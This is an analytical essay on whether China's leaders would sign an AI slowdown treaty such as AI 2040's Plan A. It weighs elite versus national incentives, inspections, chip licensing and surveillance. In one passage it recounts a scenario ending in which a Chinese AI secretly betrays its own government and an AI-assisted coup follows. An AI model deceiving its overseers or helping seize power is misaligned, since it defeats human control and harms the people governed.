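# Would China's rulers accept an international AI treaty? Elite incentives and the national interest

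## How can China's interest in an AI treaty differ from its rulers' interest?

An international AI treaty would be an agreement between states to limit how companies and governments build or use advanced artificial intelligence. No ambitious treaty would work without China, the only country besides the United States with AI companies and computing power near the frontier. Xi Jinping, who heads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces, would decide whether to sign, together with the senior officials around him. They might reject a treaty that would leave most Chinese people better off if it took away enough of their own power, or sign one that does little for the population. Political scientists have studied such differences between leaders' interests and their people's for decades, mostly to explain wars, but hardly anyone has applied their work to AI treaties.

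### An objection to AI 2040

The question took its present form in July 2026, in discussions of *AI 2040*, a scenario by a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a deal in which the United States and China track nearly all AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) from 2030 to 2040. In the scenario, weaker AI makes ordinary people rich in the meantime. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, gives a yearly payment per person of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

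A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement agreed with most of it but thought one gap could make the plan fail. The reader wrote that the scenario explains why a treaty suits China but never why it suits Xi, his inner circle and the Communist Party. The average citizen would become much wealthier, but these rulers would lose both hard power (the ability to compel, through police, soldiers or money) and soft power (the ability to get one's way through prestige and persuasion), in absolute terms and relative to their own citizens. The reader noted that the scenario gives the American president, Congress and the heads of the AI companies separate motives. The reader conceded that an outsider would find it extremely hard to assemble a comparable picture of Chinese politics, but thought the problem remained.

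According to the brief reply, China's leaders will lose the race to superintelligence if there is no treaty, and losing would put them in much greater danger of "being disempowered or even killed". China has too little computing power, and too little time for its industrial strength to make up the difference. Only major algorithmic breakthroughs, which China would also have to keep secret, could change that.

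Both comments argue from incentives, and neither offers evidence about how leaders in Beijing make decisions. The objection compares the rulers' position under a treaty with their position today, while the reply compares it with their outside option, meaning what they expect to get without a deal. Both can be right, since the rulers might sign a treaty that leaves them worse off than they are today if they expect to be even worse off without one.

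### Three payoffs under one name

Scholars of international politics often treat a state as a unitary actor, as if it were one person with one set of goals. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, did this on purpose, to find out why two rational states would ever fight when war harms both. In a footnote, he set aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while their citizens suffer the harm, though he thought such cases very important in practice. The simplification is useful for a question like Fearon's, but it can mislead when the answer depends on how rulers' interests differ from their country's. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a 2025 essay, raised this problem in AI governance before *AI 2040* appeared. It tested a proposed 20-year moratorium against Chinese politics and objected to a literature that treats signatories as "abstract geopolitical variables".

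China's interest in an AI treaty can mean at least three things: the interest of its population, its ruling elite or its leader. The population's interests include income, safety and freedom from interference. The ruling elite, the few hundred people at the top of the party, government, military and state firms, also care about keeping their posts and preserving the party's hold on the country. The leader, at present Xi, may also want to stay in office longer than the rest of the elite would like. He has to think about rivals and, eventually, about what happens to him after he leaves office.

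The interests of China and its rulers overlap. The party stakes its legitimacy on what it calls comprehensive national power, according to a 2026 issue of *China Brief*, a Jamestown Foundation newsletter, so its leaders would suffer if the country visibly weakened. But the same issue reports that Xi had purged six more generals, which served him and the generals very differently, whatever its effect on the country.

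Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* defines a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from a war divided by his or her share of what is at risk. The leader here is whoever makes the final decision, who might be a monarch, a president or the median member of an oligarchy. A leader with a ratio of one has the same incentives as the country as a whole. One who keeps most of the gains and risks little has a ratio above one, and may start wars that the country should avoid. The paper does not discuss AI treaties, but the same reasoning suggests that a ruler who would bear a large share of a treaty's losses and get only a small share of its gains may reject a treaty that the country should accept.

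The leader's interest depends on his winning coalition, the people whose support he needs to stay in power. The chair of a tennis club with 300 members may need only seven votes on a committee of twelve, so she will be tempted to resurface the courts those seven use. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this coalition from the selectorate, the wider set of people with a formal say in choosing leaders. It argues that leaders with larger coalitions put more weight on policies that work for the public. A leader with a small coalition can stay in power by giving its members favours. According to a talk in the Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, he has to give his supporters just enough that they would not do better under a rival.

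Lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2023) list the members of the ruling party as the selectorate in one-party states and its central committee as the winning coalition. This is a classroom simplification, and some generals or security chiefs in Beijing may have influence in the real coalition that party rules don't reflect. But if it is roughly right, a treaty could leave the leader less secure by taking influence from a few hundred coalition members, even while it enriches more than a billion people.

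Some invented numbers show how the three payoffs can pull apart. Let everyone's position today count as 10.

| | Today | With a treaty | No treaty, and the US wins the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 | 30 | 8 |
| Ruling elite as a body | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| The leader | 10 | 6 | 2 |

The rulers do worse in the second column than in the first, which is the basis of the objection, but better than in the third, which is the basis of the reply. Suppose that without a treaty there is some chance that the United States wins such a race, and that otherwise life goes on as it does today. The population does better with the treaty whatever that chance is. The elite do better only if the chance is above three in seven, about 43 percent, and the leader only if it is above 50 percent. At 45 percent, the elite as a body would want to sign and the leader would not. With other numbers the order could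 reverse, since a treaty that protected the leader from his rivals might appeal to him more than to his colleagues.

The reply's argument depends on how likely the rulers themselves think they are to die or be removed from power without a treaty. Its author undercuts this argument by adding that China's leaders do not yet take the situation as seriously as it deserves and see AI only as an important economic and military technology. Leaders who think that way do not expect to die or lose power without a treaty, and they would have to believe in that danger before it gave them a reason to want one.

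### Getting richer and losing power

The objection depends on distinguishing wealth from power, and absolute power from relative power. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the party-state commands 40 units of a country's resources and its citizens 60. After some years of AI-driven growth, the party-state commands 80 and the citizens 720. The rulers can now build twice as much and pay twice as many police, so their absolute power has grown. But their relative power has shrunk, because their share of resources has dropped from 40 percent to 10 and citizens have far more means to organise, move away or ignore instructions.

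The reader claimed that China's rulers would lose on both measures, but rising incomes alone cannot show that. Rodriguez and Cox, who made a video about Plan A, describe an economy that roughly doubles every year. A government that taxed even a small share of it would soon have more money than it has now. If the rulers' absolute power fell, something else in the treaty would have to be the cause, such as foreign inspectors or limits on the AI that the army and police may use.

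The relative loss is easier to believe, but it depends on who hands out the money. A family that has lost its jobs to AI and lives on a state payment may be much richer than a family with savings and its own business, but much less free to annoy a local official, because the official's superiors can stop the payment.

A third measure is power relative to foreign governments. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, distinguishes control of the global technological frontier from control at home. China could trail the United States at the frontier while AI strengthened the party-state's control at home. Rulers who care mainly about their domestic position may then be fairly comfortable without a treaty, at least until they expect the gap with the United States to become dangerous.

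### Compensating the people who lose

If a treaty made China much richer, the gains should be more than enough to compensate the officials who lose by it. A benefit given to someone so that they stop opposing a deal is called a side payment. For example, a builder might pay for his neighbour's new windows so that she drops her complaint about the noise. Fearon observes that governments can usually add side payments to a bargain or link it to other issues, and that when the issue in dispute really cannot be divided, domestic politics is often the cause.

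Lost power is hard to compensate for. A general who gives up control of a secret computing programme can take money in exchange, but he also gives up some of his ability to protect himself and his money later. This leads to what Fearon calls a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer falls through because one of them would have a reason to break it afterwards.

Fearon writes about the commitment problem between states, and the United States and China would face it with each other. It can also arise inside a government. Xi could promise his commanders rank and money if they accept inspections, but no court would make him keep his word once they had given up their leverage, and his purges of generals give them more reason to doubt it.

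### Different treaties, different losers

"AI treaty" can refer to quite different agreements, and China's rulers might accept some but not others. Plan A is a slowdown with shared inspection. The scenario also describes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which hardlyworking1's *Executive summary* describes as a complete and permanent pause. The narrowest agreements cover a single use of AI. For example, MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* cites the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

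The nuclear rule required China's rulers to give up almost nothing at home, since leaders have little apparent reason to hand decisions about nuclear weapons to a machine. A complete halt would require them to give up much more, including future growth and better surveillance tools, and they would probably still have to let inspectors in. But the July objection hardly applies to a halt, because without an AI boom there would be no sudden wealth to shift the balance between citizens and the party. The objection fits Plan A best, because that plan combines inspection with a very fast rise in wealth.

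The interests of rulers and citizens can also differ over a treaty's individual terms. In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critical essay, one commenter argued that every plan for sharing power has an otherwise identical version that gives more power to whoever carries it out. The commenter's example was a privacy rule under which AI companies do not store users' conversations, and the commenter asked why China would agree to Plan A with that rule when it could have Plan A without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that concentration of power is a matter of degree, and that a consortium of several governments is much less bad than a single dictator. That is a fair defence of the plan overall, but it does not give China's rulers a reason to prefer the version with the privacy rule, which would deprive them of information about their citizens.

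### A gap that exists everywhere and is harder to see in China

Leaders' interests can differ from their country's in democracies too. Jackson and Morelli point out that an elected leader may gain from a war that helps at the next election or benefits friendly companies. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2023) stress that the theory of winning coalitions also covers democracies, since leaders everywhere have to keep enough support with a limited budget. In American AI policy, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, defended his firm's interest by appealing to the national interest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that he told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese companies.

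Zuckerberg spoke in public, though, and anyone could compare his testimony with his business. Outsiders have much less evidence about China's leaders. A Jamestown Foundation (2025) article on where power lies in the party describes a silence at the top that has left "a void filled by rumors". The article relies instead on a general framework, in which a leader consolidates power through control of the military, the security services, the appointment of officials, propaganda and the party's own elites. Analysts can use this framework to decide where to look, but they can't use it to find out what a given general thinks about foreign inspectors in a data centre.

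Even Xi's own views have to be inferred from limited evidence. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, he mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, which one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* called his first known reference to that risk for AI specifically. The same commentary bases its interpretation on a single phrase about "inherent and secondary risks" and an essay that a party theory journal had printed the day before. It concludes that Xi may be worried about AI systems behaving unpredictably, but that neither the speech nor other policy signals make clear whether China's leaders share the concerns of AI safety researchers abroad.

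## How do AI 2040 and similar analyses treat China?

Plan A works only if China signs it, so AI 2040 has to explain why China would. The explanation mostly compares China with the United States. Apart from Xi, it barely discusses the people in Beijing who would make the decision.

### Why China signs

In the scenario, a series of alarming advances in the late 2020s convinces the American government that it cannot control AI while the race continues. Its analysts insist, in Astral Codex Ten's summary, that China would gain a dangerous advantage if America slowed down alone. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the government puts one of the candidates' bold plans into effect. In Plan A, this means offering China joint regulation. China then comes to agree in five steps.

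1. In 2029 American AI is well ahead of China's, and the United States has so much more computing power that its lead will grow.
2. The more powerful AI becomes, the more dangerous it is to be behind.
3. Under the deal both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time. For the country that is losing the race, an enforced tie is an improvement.
4. China has the same worries as the United States. Things are moving too fast, AI is disrupting society, and nobody can rule out a catastrophe for humanity.
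5. China does not have to trust the United States. The two governments trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing.

Critics have mostly challenged the first three steps, which are about relative strength. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and lists many industries in which China is ahead, from batteries and power plants to industrial robots. 1a3orn is unsure whether the lead will grow, whether eight months would be enough for the United States to dominate, and whether Beijing would notice in time if it were. Kokotajlo conceded in his reply that the argument for China's consent would be much weaker if China caught up, or failed to realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he wrote that the United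 States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind generally does.

The first step also depends on when superintelligence arrives. *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's defence of its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, argued that China would be short of chips in 2027 and 2028 because its chipmaker SMIC would still be catching up, without the lithography machines that only one Dutch company has managed to build. The group expected an intelligence explosion in those two years, a burst of progress in which AI does the research that improves AI. It agreed that China would be in a strong position if the explosion came in the 2030s instead. *AI 2040* now puts superintelligence in 2030 if there is no deal. By the group's own account, a delay of a few more years could remove China's main reason for signing.

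Another problem with the third step is that the two sides may disagree about what counts as a tie. One commentator Zvi quotes expects China to accept equality with America in AI but never a deal that makes American superiority permanent. If that is right, Zvi thinks there is probably no agreement that both governments would accept, though he adds that many treaties looked impossible before they were signed.

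The fourth step requires China's leaders to change their minds. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese policymakers want AI as a tool for manufacturing, health care, education and government, and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can). According to Friedman, the scenario's Q&A suggests that the party does not yet appreciate what superintelligence would mean but will revise its view once the stakes are clear. He objects that this treats a disagreement as a lack of information. Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that they have to share.

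Describing the party as changing its view also leaves out how the change would happen. Someone in Beijing would have to notice the danger and persuade someone else, perhaps a minister whose budget is for putting AI into factories and who might have good reasons to resist.

### America by assumption, China by forecast

*AI 2040* is a recommendation, so it can assume that America makes good choices, but it doesn't make the same assumption about other countries. According to Astral Codex Ten, America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably and will try to thwart it when that benefits them. China's consent is therefore one of the few political events in the story that *AI 2040* has to defend as a forecast. Oddly, most of the political detail is about the American side, a contrast noted in the July 2026 objection.

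Friedman reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, gives 5 to 20 percent for "Plan A (or something like it)". The looser wording may explain the higher figures.

Both ranges cover the whole chain of events, including the election of an American president who wants the deal and can get it through, so neither is an estimate of China's consent. For example, one forecaster could arrive at an overall chance of 10 percent by assuming a 20 percent chance that Washington makes a serious offer and a 50 percent chance that Beijing accepts it. Another could arrive at the same figure by assuming an 11 percent chance of an offer and about a 90 percent chance of acceptance. They would publish the same number, even though only the second thinks China is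 easy to persuade.

Friedman reports that AI 2040 puts the chance that the deal, once signed, collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 percent. Combined with the 10 percent chance of signing given above, that leaves about a 5 percent chance that the two countries sign Plan A and keep it largely intact for a decade. Astral Codex Ten mentions as precedents the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undid them, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which "barely made it two years". AI 2040 does not recommend a complete halt, partly because it expects treaties to end. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* prefers that superintelligence arrive sooner under good conditions than later in a chaotic race.

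A deal that broke down could leave everyone worse off than no deal at all. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan pauses software progress from about 2030 but lets computing power keep growing, by a factor of about 100 by 2033 and another 100 by 2040. If the deal failed at the end, a race would restart with some 10,000 times as much computing power. The plan's answer is to make sure each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing, either by fitting them with remote kill switches or by putting them in exposed places. America would build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

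China's rulers would therefore have to keep consenting for ten years while a rival controlled the switch. Xi is 73 and would turn 87 in 2040. A forecast that treats China as one person with fixed goals would not change if the leader did, but in a government, the successor might owe his position to people who had opposed the deal.

Kokotajlo has since made the plan less dependent on Beijing. In the interview, recorded in late July 2026, he said the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argued that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so a slowdown in America would slow China too. Under this approach, the United States could start without China's consent but would still need it for a lasting slowdown.

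### The continual-learning dispute

The scenario's clearest treatment of Chinese politics is an episode set in 2031, two years after the deal. A Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, meaning AI that picks up new skills on the job from fairly little data. Because the deal makes all research public, companies and nonprofits everywhere notice at once. The technique would be worth a lot of money, but it would also undermine the safety rules, which rely on testing a model before release, and help anyone running a secret project.

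China's regulators think the technique is fine. American regulators and independent risk assessors find it frightening and want a ban. The dispute goes up to the president, who calls Xi. They bargain, threaten each other and yell. Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too, and the regulators work out the details.

The episode includes a Chinese company, a group of Chinese regulators and China's leader, Xi, about as many actors as on the American side. But once Xi has agreed, the company and the regulators have no further influence on the outcome. In the story, he overrules his officials and takes a valuable product away from a Chinese firm, on the sole condition that America do the same.

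A version of the story that showed politics inside the Chinese government would need more people in it. The company probably has a patron, such as a city that gets tax income from it or a ministry that has advertised it as a national success. The army may want the method for drones that adapt in the field. Xi's concession would embarrass the regulators, who have just told the world that the method is safe. It might embarrass Xi too, because the argument is public and everyone would know that he gave way after a call from the American president. The story could change even if none of these people could stop Xi. He might ask for something in return, such as more chips, or he might agree on the phone while the company's patrons let the work continue under another name.

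1a3orn has a different complaint about the episode: the deal contains no procedure for settling such disputes short of destroying each other's data centres, so governments would hesitate to sign it. Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to impose, and that openness plus the threat of destruction would improve on the present even if countries had to improvise in each case. In the 80,000 Hours interview, which Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, he said that hundreds of officials in each government would be in constant contact, as American and Soviet staffs were during the Second World War, rather than two leaders talking by phone.

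That is more realistic, but it makes the simplification harder to defend. Hundreds of Chinese officials would be talking to Americans every day about military computing and unreleased research, in a system where such contacts can end a career. Each would have superiors and rivals to be careful around. Xi's consent would get the work started, but its daily progress would depend on how safe his officials felt.

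### What the authors ask for

AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published the day after the scenario, says its authors are "much more knowledgeable about AI than the politics of AI". It invites people who understand the politics to study how the Communist Party would approach such a deal, and whether some variant, such as one with filtered rather than total openness about research, would be much easier to agree on while keeping many of the benefits. It also asks for a more serious look at how often agreements of this kind decline, and at how far the historical cases apply to a much larger deal. AI Futures Project is considering cash prizes for good work.

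The same post has a section on American politics, with proposals for the structure of an AI regulator and for making government work better. The Communist Party appears only in one question in a closing list of details. That question is about how "the CCP" would approach the deal, as though the party had a single view. A researcher could answer it with a careful account of Chinese doctrine and still leave out which officials' careers the deal would end.

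### China in other scenarios

*AI 2027*, which members of the same group published in 2025, says slightly more about Chinese politics in one passage. Its General Secretary favours manufacturing and distrusts software companies, until hawks in the party warn him in 2026 that he can no longer ignore the AI race. He then commits fully and brings the country's AI research under state control. The disagreement inside the party lasts a few sentences and ends when he decides. After that, China behaves as a single competitor that steals an American model and tries to catch up.

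One of the two endings of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, is relevant to the later objection because China's rulers lose power after making an AI deal. The two governments reach an agreement negotiated by their AIs, but the Chinese AI secretly betrays its own government, and around 2030 protests and an AI-assisted coup bring down the Communist Party. The cause is disloyal AI rather than inspectors or rising incomes, and Plan A has safeguards against it. A Chinese official who had read *AI 2027* might still want to discuss that ending before signing a treaty.

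Analyses outside this group also often treat the party as one actor. *2028* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out two scenarios for the competition between America and China, counts the Chinese Communist Party among "authoritarian governments" that could use AI for repression. Chan's testimony more carefully separates policymakers, who want AI in factories and hospitals, from the military and security agencies, which have long sought it for offensive and defensive purposes. These two groups could easily disagree about a treaty that allowed civilian uses but restricted military and security ones.

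### The two-by-two game

Many of these analyses rest on a simple model from game theory. The United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back, and their payoffs depend on both choices. The payoffs in the table are invented, and the American one is listed first. When both race, America does better than China because it starts ahead.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
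| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |

Both countries would rather hold back together than race each other, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, America gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same incentive, so both race, and America gets 2 and China 1 when each could have had 3. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement made this argument against Plan A, saying that each side can always gain power by building stronger AI than the treaty allows. The commenter thought that greater fear of AI would only lead the two countries to set a lower limit and then break it. Another reader answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when the game's payoffs favor breaking it.

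Plan A uses inspections to change the game. Suppose a country that cheats is caught in time with probability *d*, and that both then race. China's expected payoff from cheating on an America that holds back is 4(1 − *d*) + 1*d*, or 4 − 3*d*. That is less than the 3 it gets by complying if *d* is above one third. America's expected payoff from cheating is 4 − 2*d*, so it complies only if *d* is above one half. With these numbers, the country that is behind needs less persuading, as Kokotajlo said in his reply to 1a3orn. Inspections make it possible for both countries to hold back without acting against their own interests, but a country that expects the other to race will still race.

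The calculation treats China's payoff as a single number. Suppose the 3 for mutual restraint is an average over the whole country, and the leader himself would get 0.5 from it, against 1 if both countries race. He would then turn down the deal even if *d* were 1 and nobody could cheat. Better inspections would not help, since he is not worried about American cheating, and they might make things worse if he objects to having foreign inspectors in the country. An American negotiator who relied on the table would conclude that China did not trust the verification and would offer more of it.

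The table also gives China only two options, although it could invest heavily in some kinds of AI and neglect others. Both governments choose once, whereas under Plan A they would choose again every year. The table also assumes that each country does what it has chosen, which excludes the possibility that a ministry or an army laboratory keeps racing after the leader has decided to hold back.

### The case for one decision-maker

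A forecaster who treats China as a single actor has to specify only one set of goals, for which there is at least some public evidence. Modeling ten Chinese actors would require goals for each, plus guesses about who can overrule whom. Very little is known about most of that, so a forecaster could get almost any result by adjusting the guesses. The added detail would make the forecast look better informed without making it more accurate.

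China is also unusually well suited to being modeled as a single actor. No legislature or court can independently reject a treaty that Xi has signed, while an American president who needed two thirds of the Senate would have a harder time. If one person decides and others carry out his orders, a model with one actor may describe China fairly well but the United States poorly. On this view, *AI 2040* was right to concentrate its detail on the United States.

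*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2026 essay reposted by the website Kritik Bakis, suggests another defence. It recommends that American policymakers plan for several futures, which differ partly in whether China races or holds back. According to the essay, considering only two outcomes can make planning easier, and planners can still allow for cases in between by thinking in probabilities. For example, if China invests only partly, it becomes more likely to follow closely behind the United States or even close the gap unexpectedly.

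This works well for the essay's question. An American planner who wants to know how many chips China will have in 2030 can add up what ministries, cities and companies are buying, without knowing which of them argued for it. Signing a treaty is different because a government either signs or doesn't, so the support of separate institutions can't be added up in the same way. If most institutions would accept inspections but the army would not, the government may refuse to sign, or it may sign a treaty that the army ignores.

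### The case against

The classic criticism comes from the political scientist Graham Allison, whose *Essence of Decision* (1971) explained the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in three ways. The first, the rational actor model, treats a government as a unitary actor. The second treats it as a collection of organisations that follow their own routines. For example, Soviet crews built their missile sites in Cuba to the same layout they used at home, which no strategist in Moscow would have chosen because it helped American analysts recognise the sites in aerial photographs. In the third model, officials with different jobs and interests bargain with each other, and the result may be something none of them wanted.

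*AI 2040* mostly explains China's consent with the first model. Allison's second model suggests one way Plan A could fail even if Xi were entirely sincere. The deal starts with a count of nearly all the chips in both countries. In China, provincial governments, state firms and military units would have to report their chips, and some of them are used to keeping secrets or telling their superiors what they want to hear. The total could be wrong even if nobody in Beijing had decided to cheat. American analysts who thought of China as a single actor would see a false declaration and infer a plan to deceive them. The third model concerns who bargains with whom at the top, which can only be established with evidence about particular people.

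1a3orn makes a related criticism of Plan A, which leaves out the internal incentives of the consortium of governments that would run it. 1a3orn warns against assuming that a messy system of rivals would be better replaced "with a system that you model as a point mass", because human systems are not well modelled that way. A point mass is an object that a physicist treats as if all its matter sat in one place, which is good enough for calculating a planet's orbit but not for predicting whether the planet will break apart. The same criticism applies to each government in the consortium.

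Friedman argues that *AI 2040* oversimplifies both countries. The United States is "not a unitary executive machine", he writes, citing the private owners of data centres, Congress, the courts, federal agencies, the states and the Senate. China can direct firms and build power plants quickly, but it is much less suited to independent audits, honest disclosure about military projects, or limits on the party's discretion that foreigners would believe. In his view, Plan A treats each country as if it had the best features of both, so that America can suddenly command its industry and China can become transparent.

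His point about audits is strong, because Plan A depends on what he says China does badly. But his account of China is less detailed than his account of America. He names half a dozen American institutions that could block or delay the deal. On the Chinese side he describes a single actor, "the Party", which views technological self-reliance as essential to its security and sees AI as a means of managing society. This is better than treating all of China as one actor, since the party's interests differ from the population's, but it still cannot explain a case in which the leader wants to sign and the generals do not.

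### A test for the simplification

Treating a state as a single actor is harmless when modeling the people inside it separately would not change the predicted choice. To check this, an analyst would list the people who could block a decision or quietly fail to carry it out, and ask how each of them ranks the options. A single actor is enough if they all rank the options the same way, or if they disagree but the leader can impose his choice without losing much himself.

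The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons passes easily, because it is hard to think of anyone in Beijing with a reason to oppose it. China's total spending on chips probably passes too, for the reason given above.

Plan A's prediction about China may depend on treating the country as a single actor. The single-actor model predicts that China signs if it expects to lose the race. A leader who fears his own generals more than American AI might refuse even then, while one who wants foreign inspectors to watch those generals might sign even when China is not losing. In the 2031 dispute, whether the single-actor model is enough depends on what the analyst wants to predict. Xi could well say yes on the phone under either model, but to predict whether the research stops, the analyst needs a model that includes a company, its patrons and an army.

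## What would a treaty give China's rulers, and what would it take away?

According to the July objection, Plan A would leave China's rulers with less power over their own citizens. Whether it would depends on the plan's terms. Some would let foreigners see things the party keeps secret, but others would give the party tools of control it lacks today. Hardly anyone has examined the terms from the party's side, so judging them mostly means applying general research on autocracies to a plan written for Americans.

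Effects that AI would have anyway are no reason for the rulers to refuse a treaty. AI would probably make many Chinese people richer, and put many out of work, with or without one. But American inspectors would be in Chinese data centres only because of the treaty.

### What foreigners would see

Plan A depends on foreign inspectors in the licensed data centres, which Astral Codex Ten calls whitesites. The inspectors check that the monitoring equipment works and that nobody has tampered with it. The party would find it harder to keep secrets from the United States, but it would not obviously lose any power over Chinese citizens. If inspectors found a centre in Guizhou training software for the riot police, they would have no clear right to stop it unless the system exceeded the agreed ceiling on capabilities. The army and the security services would lose more than the rest of the elite, since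 they have the most to hide. Xi might even gain, because the inspectors would give him a count of his subordinates' chips that the subordinates could not easily falsify.

Inspections would extend beyond data centres. If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew by 150 and 100 percent a year, America's would be nine times the size of China's after ten years, so the plan confines AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all parties monitor. Foreign monitors in the country's most productive factories sound humiliating for the party, but it has some experience with such zones. From 1980 it let foreign companies into Shenzhen and a few other places, under different rules from the rest of the country, and kept its political monopoly.

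The plan also requires AI companies to publish their research. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this covers how they train their models but not their customers' conversations. One of his reasons is that people deserve to know exactly which values a company puts into its AI. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese company that described its training honestly would have to describe its censorship too. That would embarrass the party, though few Chinese users would be surprised. In return, Chinese companies could read how their American competitors train their models, and China would gain more from this exchange because it is behind.

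Access to foreign AI could be a bigger problem for the party than published research. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, the AIs trained under the deal are available to everyone in the world, and voters, politicians and journalists come to trust and rely on AI forecasters. The party claims to know where history is going, so it would not welcome a widely trusted forecaster that disagreed. Beijing could probably keep such systems out, since each country regulates its own companies and no global regulator could overrule it. But the plan would then lose some of the benefits expected from openness.

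### Licensed chips and a rival's off switch

To control the chip supply jointly, the two governments would tell a few companies, including designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and manufacturers such as TSMC and SMIC, to send chips only to licensed customers. Both governments would send inspectors to check. China's rulers would no longer be free to build as many AI chips as they liked. But someone would have to choose the licensed customers inside China, and an official who can refuse a company its chips has power over it. Ordinary households would hardly notice the treaty. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that the plan mainly regulates specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100, which costs about $40,000, so almost no phone or laptop would need a licence.

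The rulers would have more reason to fear depending on computing power that a rival can disable. 1a3orn imagines how a senior decision-maker in Beijing or Washington would see the choice. The danger that some AI takes over is diffuse and uncertain, while signing creates a concrete danger by putting the economy at the mercy of the country's greatest rival. An unstable American president might disable the computing power for reasons unrelated to AI. Nuclear deterrence relies on radar that can show whether missiles are in the air. No comparable instrument exists for detecting a dangerous AI project, and the experts who would have to identify such a project often disagree.

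A sudden shutdown would also be a domestic emergency for a party that governs without elections. By the late 2030s the same data centres might run factories, welfare payments and police cameras, so the party could lose part of its means of control just when people had most reason to protest. American leaders would face similar chaos, but voters could replace them at the next election without changing the political system. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum whom Zvi quotes, sees an advantage in the arrangement because it lets a few governments cause a computing shortage for everyone, whereas other proposals let them single out the people they dislike. That symmetry might reassure the party, particularly if China's economy depended less on AI than America's did. In that case, 1a3orn notes, China might even gain from a mutual shutdown.

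### Better tools for watching citizens

Plan A would also strengthen the party at home by banning new advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A dissident with such a model can ask it for help without leaving a record on anyone else's computer. After the ban, she would have to use a weaker model or send her questions to a monitored data centre. Chinese AI companies would lose some influence abroad, since they have won many foreign users by giving their models away. Kokotajlo told 1a3orn that Plan A would still work without the ban.

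The monitored data centres would give governments extraordinary access to how people use AI. In 1a3orn's account, inspectors tap the optical cables and can read the traffic as plain text. The scenario reserves a little computing power for customers whose conversations nobody stores. It allows up to 100,000 H100-equivalents (units of computing power equal to one H100 chip) with full privacy protection, 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic form and 100 billion with none. If the world used its full allowance, full protection would cover about one millionth of it. In the scenario, nearly the whole economy runs on AI by then, and 1a3orn argues that a government that could see how people use AI could see almost everything, including the advice politicians get from their AI assistants.

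American critics find this frightening. Ramez Naam wrote that the plan's proposals violate the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments and are "a recipe for authoritarianism", although he accepts that the intent is the opposite. China's rulers may find the same feature one of the most attractive parts of the deal, because they could defend their surveillance of AI as compliance with a treaty that the United States had helped to write.

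The treaty would add less to the party's surveillance powers than it seems to, because the party can already order Alibaba to hand over its users' conversations. Kokotajlo made a similar point in reply to 1a3orn, arguing that surveillance would be worse under every other plan except a complete halt, since fewer companies would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. In China, the treaty would mainly extend surveillance by removing alternatives, such as downloadable models and unregistered private servers. Whoever controlled the monitoring could also read what ministers and generals asked AI, which would probably help the leader more than the rest of the elite.

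### Evidence from facial recognition

The best evidence that AI helps autocrats comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman asked whether facial recognition had helped local governments prevent protests. They took 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database compiled from news reports, and matched them by place to almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019.

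"AI-tocracy", a 2023 paper on China, found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it, in the quarter after an episode of unrest. A simple comparison of places with many and few cameras would not show whether the purchases worked, because places that expect trouble buy more cameras. The paper therefore used the weather, which affects how much people protest and which local governments cannot control. In areas that had already bought a lot of the technology, weather that usually favours protests led to fewer of them than it did elsewhere.

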